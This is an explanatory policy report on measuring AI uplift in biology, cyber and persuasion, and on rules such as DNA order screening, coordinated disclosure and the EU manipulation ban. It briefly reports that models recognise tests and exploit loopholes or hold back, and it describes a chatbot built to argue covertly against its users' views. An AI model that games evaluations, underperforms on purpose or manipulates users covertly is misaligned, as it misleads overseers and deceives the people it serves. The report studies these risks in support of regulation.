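*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, run in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

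Participants had eight weeks, an equipped laboratory and safety training, but no other instruction. They had to work out the procedures and pick the right materials themselves. Three of the five tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease) formed the core of a procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

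Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. AI seemed to help more with parts of the work. With it, 68.8% of people grew cells, compared with 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps, and more people reached each step with AI than without it in 21 of them. In an analysis added afterwards, they combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

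The trial was too small for its main question. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. With so few people finishing, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For an 80% chance of detecting a change in the success rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

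people. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, that is 317 per group, or about four times as many people as took part.

Because of this uncertainty, the result of a legal test could depend mainly on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that more than doubles novices' success at such tasks. If officials must prove that a model exceeds the limit, the mid-2025 models pass, because the interval for the combined estimate extends well below 2. If the developer must prove that a model stays within the limit, the same models fail, because the interval also extends above 2.

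Time is a further obstacle. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers says it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Companies launched four new leading models while the trial was running, and they usually release a model only days or weeks after finishing it. The organiser therefore proposes running perhaps two trials a year to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model are still reliable. This makes sense only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do for a model that people have already downloaded.

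### Why written tests show more uplift

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Novices worked on difficult biology questions or programming problems from eight collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

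On three of the four collections with scores for experts, novices with AI also beat the experts, who worked without it. The comparison slightly favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The sample was also small. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between AI and no AI, and 47 people with scientific and programming experience worked on the longer problems, usually one each. Ten people may not represent novices well, even if each answers many questions.

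Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that uplift so far has been mainly digital, but they warn against comparing the sizes of estimates from different kinds of study. The gap between 4.16 and 1.42 therefore does not show that most of AI's help is lost in the laboratory. Part of the reason is that a high success rate without AI limits how large the ratio can be. Since 55.3% of the internet group grew cells successfully, the ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded.

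The age of the models matters too. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI trial with 100 participants in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, gave at most a mild, non-significant advantage in written work on biological threats. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. Written tests therefore do not always show large uplift, and the newer models probably explain some of the change.

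AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A regulator could save money by testing only the model, but the score would then measure knowledge that some users cannot get from the model. Question sets also become less useful over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. It found that many tasks no longer give useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

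Developers have started to use other kinds of test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several that OpenAI reported with its newest models. In one, the model predicts which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments will support. Because the results are unpublished, the model cannot have memorised them, but 21 experiments would be a weak basis for a legal limit. In another test, the model carries out a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms.

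### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

How long the trial's reassuring result holds depends on why the novices failed in the laboratory. Better chatbots would not help much if the novices lacked hands-on skill, but would soon make the result out of date if the novices failed because the chatbots were wrong.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks for the DNA task. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) finished. Poor hands-on skill seems to explain only part of this low rate, because many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with the right pieces and a workable method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) finished.

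The models had often given wrong advice at this stage, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. The 41% may overstate how well the other participants would have done with the right materials, because the people who got them right were probably also more careful in the lab. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to today's models.

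Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that inexperience was never much of a barrier. They say people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it, and that only skills such as diagnosing unfamiliar failures take years. Their examples are mostly students, who have teachers. In the trial, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which supports their claim about the easier skills. There is less support for extending it to the whole procedure, which only one participant in 17 completed.

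### From a harmless task to a real attack

The harmless substitutes used in these trials can lead to overestimates or underestimates of the risk. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. An attacker would have to obtain everything, join the steps together and produce something that spreads and makes people ill, so success at the substitute tasks overstates how close a novice is to an attack.

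But participants worked only four hours a day and had to promise not to study at home. None of them was a trained biologist, and a person with some training can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Machines may also replace some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a laboratory robot, following scripts written by an OpenAI model, assembled DNA correctly.

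Even a perfect measurement of uplift would leave the size of the danger open. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. Simple arithmetic can produce that answer, although the forecasters may have reasoned differently. If novices account for a share $s$ of the initial risk, and AI multiplies only their part by $u$, the total risk changes by a factor of

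$$1 + s(u-1)$$

With fivefold uplift, the total risk doubles if novices account for a quarter of the initial risk, but rises by only 4% if they account for 1%. The trial measures $u$, but $s$ depends on how many people want to cause an outbreak and what else stops them, which no laboratory can measure.

### Simulated attacks that a program can score

The gap between test and reality is much smaller in cyber, because breaking into a simulated network takes many of the same actions as breaking into a real one. Testers can hide a string of characters where a model can reach it only by breaking in, and a program then checks whether the model found it. Nobody has to judge the quality of an attempt, and testers can reset the network and repeat the test.

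The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks are tests of this general kind. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts on one of them, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the range would narrow to about 50% to 70%, but the extra attempts would take more computing time. Repeating the biology trial ten times would require recruiting 1,530 novices.

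These tests usually have no comparison group, so strictly they don't measure uplift. They show what a model can do alone, with at most an estimate of the time a person would need. A skilled criminal might mainly work faster with the model, while a beginner might gain an ability that would otherwise take years to acquire. The missing comparison matters less as models become more autonomous, because the user's skill hardly matters if the model can carry out the whole attack.

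Automatic scoring can overstate or understate a model's skill. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model could find the secret string through a mistake in the simulation and get credit for a skill it lacks, or hold back because it has recognised the test. Testers therefore still need to read at least some of the logs. A simulated network also contains only the defenders and careless employees its builders included, so a high score cannot be converted directly into a number of successful crimes.

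### The HAWK attack

A result from July 2026 shows the same abilities outside a simulation. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a recipient check who sent a file and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took 60 hours of work by the model and about $100,000 in usage costs.

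The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which cryptographers measure in bits. Each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength of a scheme that takes $2^{128}$ steps to break leaves $2^{64}$ steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

Cryptographers can check a result like this without trusting whoever produced it, by following the mathematics or running the attack on a smaller version of the scheme. But a single case is limited evidence of what AI adds. Nobody gave a similar researcher 60 hours without Claude, and one success doesn't show how often the same approach fails on other schemes. The two years of human review are a rough baseline at best, since the reviewers presumably weren't working on HAWK full time.

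HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed the scheme, so finding the weakness protected future users, though an attacker could have used the same skill. If HAWK had already been protecting bank transfers, replacing it could have taken years, and a criminal who found the weakness first would have had a strong reason to keep it secret.

A legal cap on a model's score in cyber tests would have prevented this discovery as well as the crimes the cap was meant to stop. It would be more sensible to test what an unvetted customer can get the model to do with its safeguards on, and to let vetted defenders use its full abilities. Testers could run the same simulations for this, changing only whether the safeguards are on.

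### Chatbots against champion debaters

Persuasion researchers can measure the effect itself, so they don't need a harmless substitute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it by text with an AI model or a human persuader. A control group chatted about something non-political.

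The 56 elite human debaters, including four world champions, had good reasons to try hard. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some were then coached, which included practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place, and came back for another round.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's advantage, in points (95% interval) |
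|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters vanished (0.0 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, whether or not the claims were true. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims they heard had almost no correlation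 (0.05) with how much they felt the other side was making things up.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity that the canvassers' firm had spent years raising money for. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) is a more precise estimate. People may give more freely from a bonus they have just received than from their savings.

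When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating roughly four and a half months later.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

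All of those people had agreed to a conversation with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, and randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks.

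For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.000 to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412). After the experiment, Velez and colleagues also converted the results into votes in a hypothetical referendum. By that measure, covert argument moved 1% of people (−1.6 to 3.7), an effect that could easily be zero, and the open conversation moved 21% (16.9 to 24.9).

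The main obstacle was that people seldom talked about anything relevant. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for all three groups. By the end, 60% had seen it. Users averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income if their chatbot argued for it, and 1.8 if it argued against it. If people had the ten conversations a week they were paid for, the subject came up in roughly 2% to 4% of them.

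Rarity is only part of the explanation. If the whole effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, it averaged about 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations among them, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is presumably less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to favour it. Compared with a balanced chatbot, it moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and the difference was 0.101 three weeks later. A slanted chatbot can evidently change minds when a user raises the relevant subject, for example by asking for help with a ballot.

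The tenfold gap between open and covert persuasion may also shrink with time. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas some of the covert mentions were weeks old. If the open effect fell to a seventh of its size, as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, it would drop from 0.36 to about 0.05. This is only a rough guide, because the studies used different issues, countries and models. The covert effect would presumably also fade once the chatbot stopped arguing.

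### What this means for disclosure rules and short tests

Requiring companies to disclose covert persuasion may not protect people much, because the large effects came from conversations in which the chatbot argued openly. Labels on AI-generated content have not protected them much either.

Disclosure is better justified as a way to hold companies to account. Velez and colleagues argue that a company seeking a meaningful effect would have to persuade openly, which is easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers. For covert persuasion, notifying users is less useful than requiring companies to show auditors the chatbot's hidden instructions, because a user who sees one remark about basic income can't tell whether it is part of a pattern. An auditor could also run thousands of automated conversations about money and jobs and count how often the chatbot leans one way. This needs no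 volunteers, but the auditor has to guess which subjects to check.

A test based on a single conversation measures how strongly a chatbot can persuade someone who has agreed to listen. The average effect on a population also depends on how many people the chatbot reaches. An open conversation that moves opinion by 21 points needs to reach only about 5% of people to have the same average effect as a covert campaign that moves everyone by 1 point. Single-conversation tests are therefore fairly informative about uses where the persuader starts the conversation, such as fundraising, scams or political campaigns that text voters one by one. They probably exaggerate the danger from an assistant that people mostly ask about recipes and spreadsheets. Companion chatbots might fall between the two, and neither experiment covers them.

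### Which outcomes a regulator could measure

| | Biology | Cyber | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured outcome | Success at harmless laboratory tasks | Success in breaking into a simulated network | Change in opinions or donations |
| Usual comparison | Novices with only the internet | None, or an estimate of the time a person would need | A neutral conversation or a human persuader |
| Cost and speed | $1.9 million and more than a year for one trial | Many runs with no volunteers, once the network exists | Minutes per person for open persuasion, weeks for covert |
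| Safety | Requires harmless substitutes | Safe if the network is isolated | Low risk for most topics, if people consent |
| Main gap between test and harm | Materials, further steps and the attacker's intentions | Real defenders, and defensive uses of the same skill | Real exposure, fading effects and no agreed definition of manipulation |

Cyber is the best candidate for a performance-based rule in terms of cost and speed. An expert body could require that a model with its safeguards on fail to complete a set of attacks on simulated networks, repeat the test for each release, and replace the networks as models master them. The rule would work poorly for downloadable models, because users can remove the safeguards. The regulator would have to test those models with the safeguards off, and the rule would then restrict defenders as well.

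Persuasion is a less obvious case because it is hard to say where to set the limit, even though a change in opinion is fairly easy to measure. A cap on persuasiveness would penalise a chatbot for raising money for Save the Children, or for convincing someone with true and relevant facts. A limit on false claims would be easier to defend, and Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that researchers can fact-check claims across thousands of conversations. But such a limit would miss a campaign that misleads people with carefully selected truths.

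A limit on the length and speed of replies would also be easy to enforce, and in the experiment such a limit removed the AI's advantage over the best human debaters. But it would be a technology-based rule and would make chatbots worse at nearly everything else. Even with the limit, the AI persuaded people about as well as a coached champion, and it could talk to a million people at once.

For biology, a pass mark based on uplift trials looks unworkable at present. The trials take longer than the interval between models, and it would be hard to recruit enough participants every few months to determine whether a model doubles novices' success. The trials are more useful for deciding when companies need stronger safeguards, and the organiser writing for METR argues that companies should develop those safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Officials can still set performance standards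 at other points in the chain, such as the screening of DNA orders, which can be tested without growing anything in a laboratory.

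## Case histories: rules and safeguards already used in the three domains

DNA suppliers began screening orders long before chatbots became a concern, and software engineers have argued for decades about how to report flaws. Rules on AI persuasion are much newer, and a US court has already struck some of them down.

### DNA screening as a voluntary practice

In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook in New York made infectious poliovirus from a published sequence and commercially available pieces of DNA, without starting from live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the industry reacted. One supplier, Blue Heron, had already agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens, but many others did not check their orders. In 2006 a Guardian reporter invented a company and had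 a fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. The fragment contained 78 of the genome's roughly 185,000 letters, so it mainly threatened the industry's reputation.

Suppliers also feared clumsy laws. A 2004 US statute made it a serious crime to make a virus with more than 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, a definition that arguably covered the smallpox vaccine. The first industry consortium relied on volunteers and became inactive. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed to compare orders automatically with a preselected list of dangerous sequences, which they would keep updating. This method was quicker and cheaper than having experts review each match, but less thorough. The two manufacturers dropped the plan within months and helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check customers and have an expert review any worrying match.

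The US government issued voluntary guidance on synthetic DNA in 2010 and promised to review it regularly. Revising it needed no vote in Congress, but officials started a review in 2018, let it lapse, started again in 2020 and finished in 2023. By then, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains, the original was out of date because people could rebuild a pathogen from several fragments. The new version told suppliers to look for dangerous stretches of 50 letters instead of 200. It also covered RNA and harmful sequences from unregulated organisms.

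In December 2006, a government advisory board recommended requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from nucleic acid suppliers that screen orders. The White House made this a condition of life sciences funding in 2024, under a framework summarised in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. But suppliers only had to declare that they complied. President Biden had ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests. Neither had delivered them when President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

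Voluntary screening seems to have left gaps. Experts estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). In a test that became public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The industry objected that the orders came from a legitimate research organisation, the kind of customer that suppliers are supposed to serve. That is a fair point about the customer check, but it doesn't explain why so few suppliers noticed the sequence. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* sets out a better design, which varies both the customer and the sequence to distinguish failures in customer checks from failures in sequence screening.

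### The US policy of 5 November 2026

The replacement policy came 15 months after its deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, along with any benchtop synthesisers (machines that print DNA inside a laboratory). To be certified, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more letters through a screening service that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesisers must not run any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

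The government will phase in these duties over 340 days, and they take full effect in October 2027. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The largest change from 2024 is that suppliers' own declarations are no longer enough. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, NIST will set the standards and check screening services against them, while the health department keeps a public list of approved suppliers. NIST must also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them, and run mock attacks on suppliers and screening services.

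The policy makes NIST's work "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Science, says that Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move to verification real progress but doubts that the money will come. NIST has a lot to do in a short time, and the last set of specifications never appeared. If NIST is late again, officials will have to postpone the deadline, fall back on suppliers' own declarations or leave researchers without an approved supplier.

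### Buyers and routes outside the policy

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) cites an estimate that the federal government funds 75% of American life sciences research, and puts US buyers' share of the world market for synthetic DNA at 30% to 40%. If purchases followed research funding, the policy would directly cover about 23% to 30% of that market. The true share may well be lower, since drug companies are among the biggest buyers. But a supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone.

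A supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen orders. The cost of screening has risen as a share of the price as DNA has become cheaper to make. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order just for checking that the buyer has a legitimate purpose. That is little for a research laboratory, but it matters to a supplier competing on price, which helps explain why manufacturers want a law that binds their competitors too. In June 2026 some of their leaders signed an open letter for compulsory screening alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

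A gap of this size matters more than the average level of screening suggests. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening work. By 2030 they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen and that each of these catches a dangerous order 90% of the time. A supplier picked at random would then catch it with probability

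$$0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$$

An attacker who kept trying suppliers at random would need an average of 1/0.28, or about 3.6, attempts to succeed. Screening on this scale therefore works mainly if somebody investigates the first refusal, which makes the reporting duty as important as the software. An attacker who already knows which suppliers don't screen needs only one attempt, so Joshua and colleagues also want attackers to remain unsure which suppliers might let an order through. The public list of approved suppliers helps honest researchers comply, but it works against that aim by showing attackers which suppliers to avoid.

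Other routes remain open. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Science that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy leaves existing benchtop machines in use, since it only encourages manufacturers to buy them back. Gronvall also noted that scientists can modify pathogens without synthesising DNA from scratch.

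Congress could close the gap for private buyers. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would make every supplier to US customers screen and would add audits and mock attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House has its own bill. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills early in the session that begins in January 2027, with binding rules within a year of enactment and a review every two years. The November policy, which a future president can rewrite, requires a review only every four years.

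The United Kingdom's guidance of October 2024 resembles the American guidance of 2023 and is also voluntary. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, goes further than the US policy. It would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. China has no national rule, although large Chinese suppliers belong to the industry consortium and say they screen.

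### Why a specific rule can work although AI moves fast

According to theory, planning duties suit a fast-moving domain in which experts disagree. DNA screening is a much more specific rule, but it can still work. Most people can turn a sequence into a molecule most easily by buying it, whoever designed the sequence, so officials don't have to settle how much a chatbot helps a novice.

The policy also separates what changes slowly from what changes fast. The duty to screen every order can stay the same for years while NIST updates the list and the algorithm. An example from 2025 shows why this is necessary. Wittmann and colleagues, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that screening software was less likely to recognise them. They warned the software's makers before publishing,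 and the makers improved their tools, which then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A law that had prescribed the old matching method would have delayed that repair. (The tests took place on computers, so nobody knows how many of the remaining designs would have been toxic.)

Experts agree more about how to screen customers than about which sequences to screen. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares recent international, British, American and industry rules and finds that they agree in five areas, including identity checks for every buyer and proof of legitimate use for dangerous sequences. But *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* lists a lack of clear definitions among the gaps that lead to uneven screening. The US government's 2010 and 2023 guidance covered any sequence unique to a regulated organism, whereas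 its final 2024 framework covered only those known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

Advances in DNA synthesis threaten the screening rule more than advances in chatbots do. Joshua and colleagues report new ways to assemble genomes from very short pieces, so screening gene-length orders is no longer enough. They accept that screening may one day become less robust than they had hoped, and say that, as far as they know, nobody works full time on securing benchtop DNA synthesizers. Screening depends on how DNA is sold today, and cheap, unrestricted synthesizers could remove that checkpoint.

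Nobody has shown that screening has prevented an attack, and attacks are too rare for a before-and-after comparison. Regulators can instead measure coverage and detection, which they can't do for most AI rules.

### Telling the maker first: how software flaws become public

Wittmann and colleagues borrowed their procedure from software security, where it is called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a deadline, then publishes after it passes, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install the fix.

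The deadline is a compromise. If researchers publish a flaw at once, criminals can use it before anyone has a defence, but keeping it secret indefinitely gives the maker less reason to fix it quickly, and a criminal may find it independently.

The evidence of an effect is better for disclosing software flaws than for DNA screening. Arora and colleagues (2010) estimated in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure raises the chance that a software maker releases a fix at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Project Zero's comparison has no control group, and large companies were investing more in security anyway.

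A software fix protects only those who install it. The security company Bitsight found in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to deal with flaws on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Federal agencies have legal deadlines for the listed flaws, but most organisations in the data do not, so the gap is probably due more to publicity and the evident danger than to legal duty.

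AI makes every step of vulnerability disclosure more urgent. By comparing a program before and after a fix, a model may be able to identify the flaw and work out how to attack computers that haven't installed the update. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows by about 55% during a 90-day disclosure period. Researchers can shorten the deadline, but hospitals, for example, still need time to test and install the update.

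### Reporting within 24 hours

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act turns part of this custom into law. Since 11 September 2026, makers of products with digital elements, from operating systems to baby monitors, have had to report any flaw in their products once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Severe security incidents follow a similar timetable, with a month for the final report. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Most of the Act's other duties, such as secure design and free security updates, apply from December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

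Dozens of security specialists objected to the draft in 2023. They feared that a government database of unfixed flaws would be a tempting target for spies, and that some governments might use the flaws themselves. The final Act limits the reporting duty to flaws that attackers are already exploiting and lets a national team delay passing on sensitive details.

These duties fit the profile of cyber reasonably well, although the theory implied frequently updated tests instead. A 24-hour reporting deadline doesn't depend on tests or forecasts of what attackers will do next, so it won't become outdated when models score near the top of current benchmarks. But it applies only after an attack, and three months of reports are not enough to show whether it reduces harm.

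### Giving defenders a head start

AI developers can also delay access to a dangerous skill. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology companies and maintainers of important open-source software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally strong model. OpenAI has a similar scheme in which vetted security professionals face fewer refusals.

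Staged access gives defenders a short head start. AISI estimates that downloadable models match the cyber ability of closed ones after 4 to 7 months. Bitsight's median fix time is 174 days (about 5.7 months), so many organisations would still be installing fixes when attackers caught up. When Anthropic announced the programme, it said that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Staged access therefore helps most when defenders can act on what they find, which depends on the model and on how many engineers are available to write and install fixes.

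The list also favours organisations the developer already knows. A bank can get on it more easily than a small-town water company, although attackers may prefer to target the water company. The safeguard is voluntary, so a competitor can undo it by releasing an equally capable model to everyone.

### Removing hacking material from training

Access limits are useless for a model that anyone can download. The Chinese developer Moonshot instead removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 and made available for download in November. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

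The removal cancelled about a sixth of the gain over the older model (9.5 of 57.5 points). The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the test. Neither figure measures how many real attacks would fail, and a somewhat lower success rate matters little to an attacker who can try again.

In biology the same approach seems to work better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of fairly small models. The models lacked that knowledge but showed no visible loss of other abilities, and they resisted attempts to teach it to them through further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the removed material. They could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

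The difference probably arises because dangerous biology depends partly on specialised facts, whereas hacking depends on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. This case is among the closest to a direct comparison of one safeguard in two domains, and it supports the matching claim. But the trait that matters here is how far a developer can separate the harmful ability from the useful one, which neither pace nor coherence describes. The comparison is also rough because the models differ greatly in size and the tests have little in common.

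### Who should pay for a cyberattack?

In November 2026 the White House AI task force made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks, according to Newsroom America's listing of a think tank's technology update. The recommendations don't change anyone's legal position until Congress, a state or a court acts on them, so there is no effect to measure yet.

The effect of any such law would depend on who had to pay. Attackers are often abroad or unknown, which leaves the developer of the AI model, the maker of the flawed software and the company that failed to update it. Making the AI developer liable would encourage stricter safeguards, but a victim would have to show which model the attacker used, and a downloadable model may leave no record. A software maker is easier to identify, and the EU has chosen to make software makers liable to consumers. From 9 December 2026, member states must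 apply a revised product liability law that covers software, including some harm caused by missing security updates. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but companies that lose revenue to an attack have to rely on other law.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

For persuasion, the most direct rule is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability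 or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

Velez and colleagues' experiment with a chatbot that argued covertly shows how hard these conditions are to prove. The deception was deliberate, but the average effect could easily have been zero, and slightly changing someone's opinion about basic income hardly does them significant harm. The ban is much better suited to a chatbot that talks a lonely pensioner out of her savings than to a campaign that nudges a million voters. There seems to be no public record of a fine under the ban so far.

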